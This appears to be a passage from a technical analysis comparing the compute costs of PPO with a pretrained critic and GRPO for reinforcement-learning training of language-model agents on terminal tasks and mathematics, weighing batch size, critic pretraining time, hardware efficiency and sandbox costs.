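For terminal agents, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8 after 91 hours. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 hours to reach 32.9. At 2,048 responses, where the scores tie, GRPO took 18 to 29% less compute than the two PPO variants. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update reached the highest test average of any run, including those with larger batches. On these estimates, a critic is worth its extra compute only when the total compute available is small.

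The 91 hours exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 hours and was shared by every PPO run. A developer who trains only one model can't spread that time over several runs, so PPO's total rises to about 141 hours, still well under half of GRPO's 342.

The learning rate is another reason to doubt the saving. GRPO could also have reached 32.9 with 128 responses per update and longer training. If each doubling of the batch at a fixed learning rate requires 50 to 67% more responses, as in the experiment of Li and colleagues, two doublings more than double the number needed. GRPO with the smaller batch would then have reached its score in roughly 120 to 150 hours, about the same as PPO with pretraining included. This is only a rough guess, because it extrapolates from mathematics to terminal tasks and from one model to another. Running GRPO with 128 responses for 400 or 600 updates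 would test it with little compute.

Small batches also use processors less efficiently. In the PPO runs of Li and colleagues, collecting four times as many responses on the same hardware took only 1.74 times as long. Wei and colleagues assumed the same generation speed for all terminal runs, which implies that the developer uses less hardware for smaller batches. On a fixed cluster, the small PPO run would lose some of its advantage.

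Costs outside the training machines favor the critic because they rise with the number of attempts, while the critic adds costs only on those machines. Each terminal attempt occupies a sandbox for 26 to 30 turns on average, and the estimates don't include the sandboxes' computing time. Training other agents also means paying for search queries, outside services or a second model that grades the result. If each attempt is expensive enough, PPO could be cheaper even at batch sizes where GRPO now costs less, provided that the critic still lets PPO reach the same score with fewer attempts.
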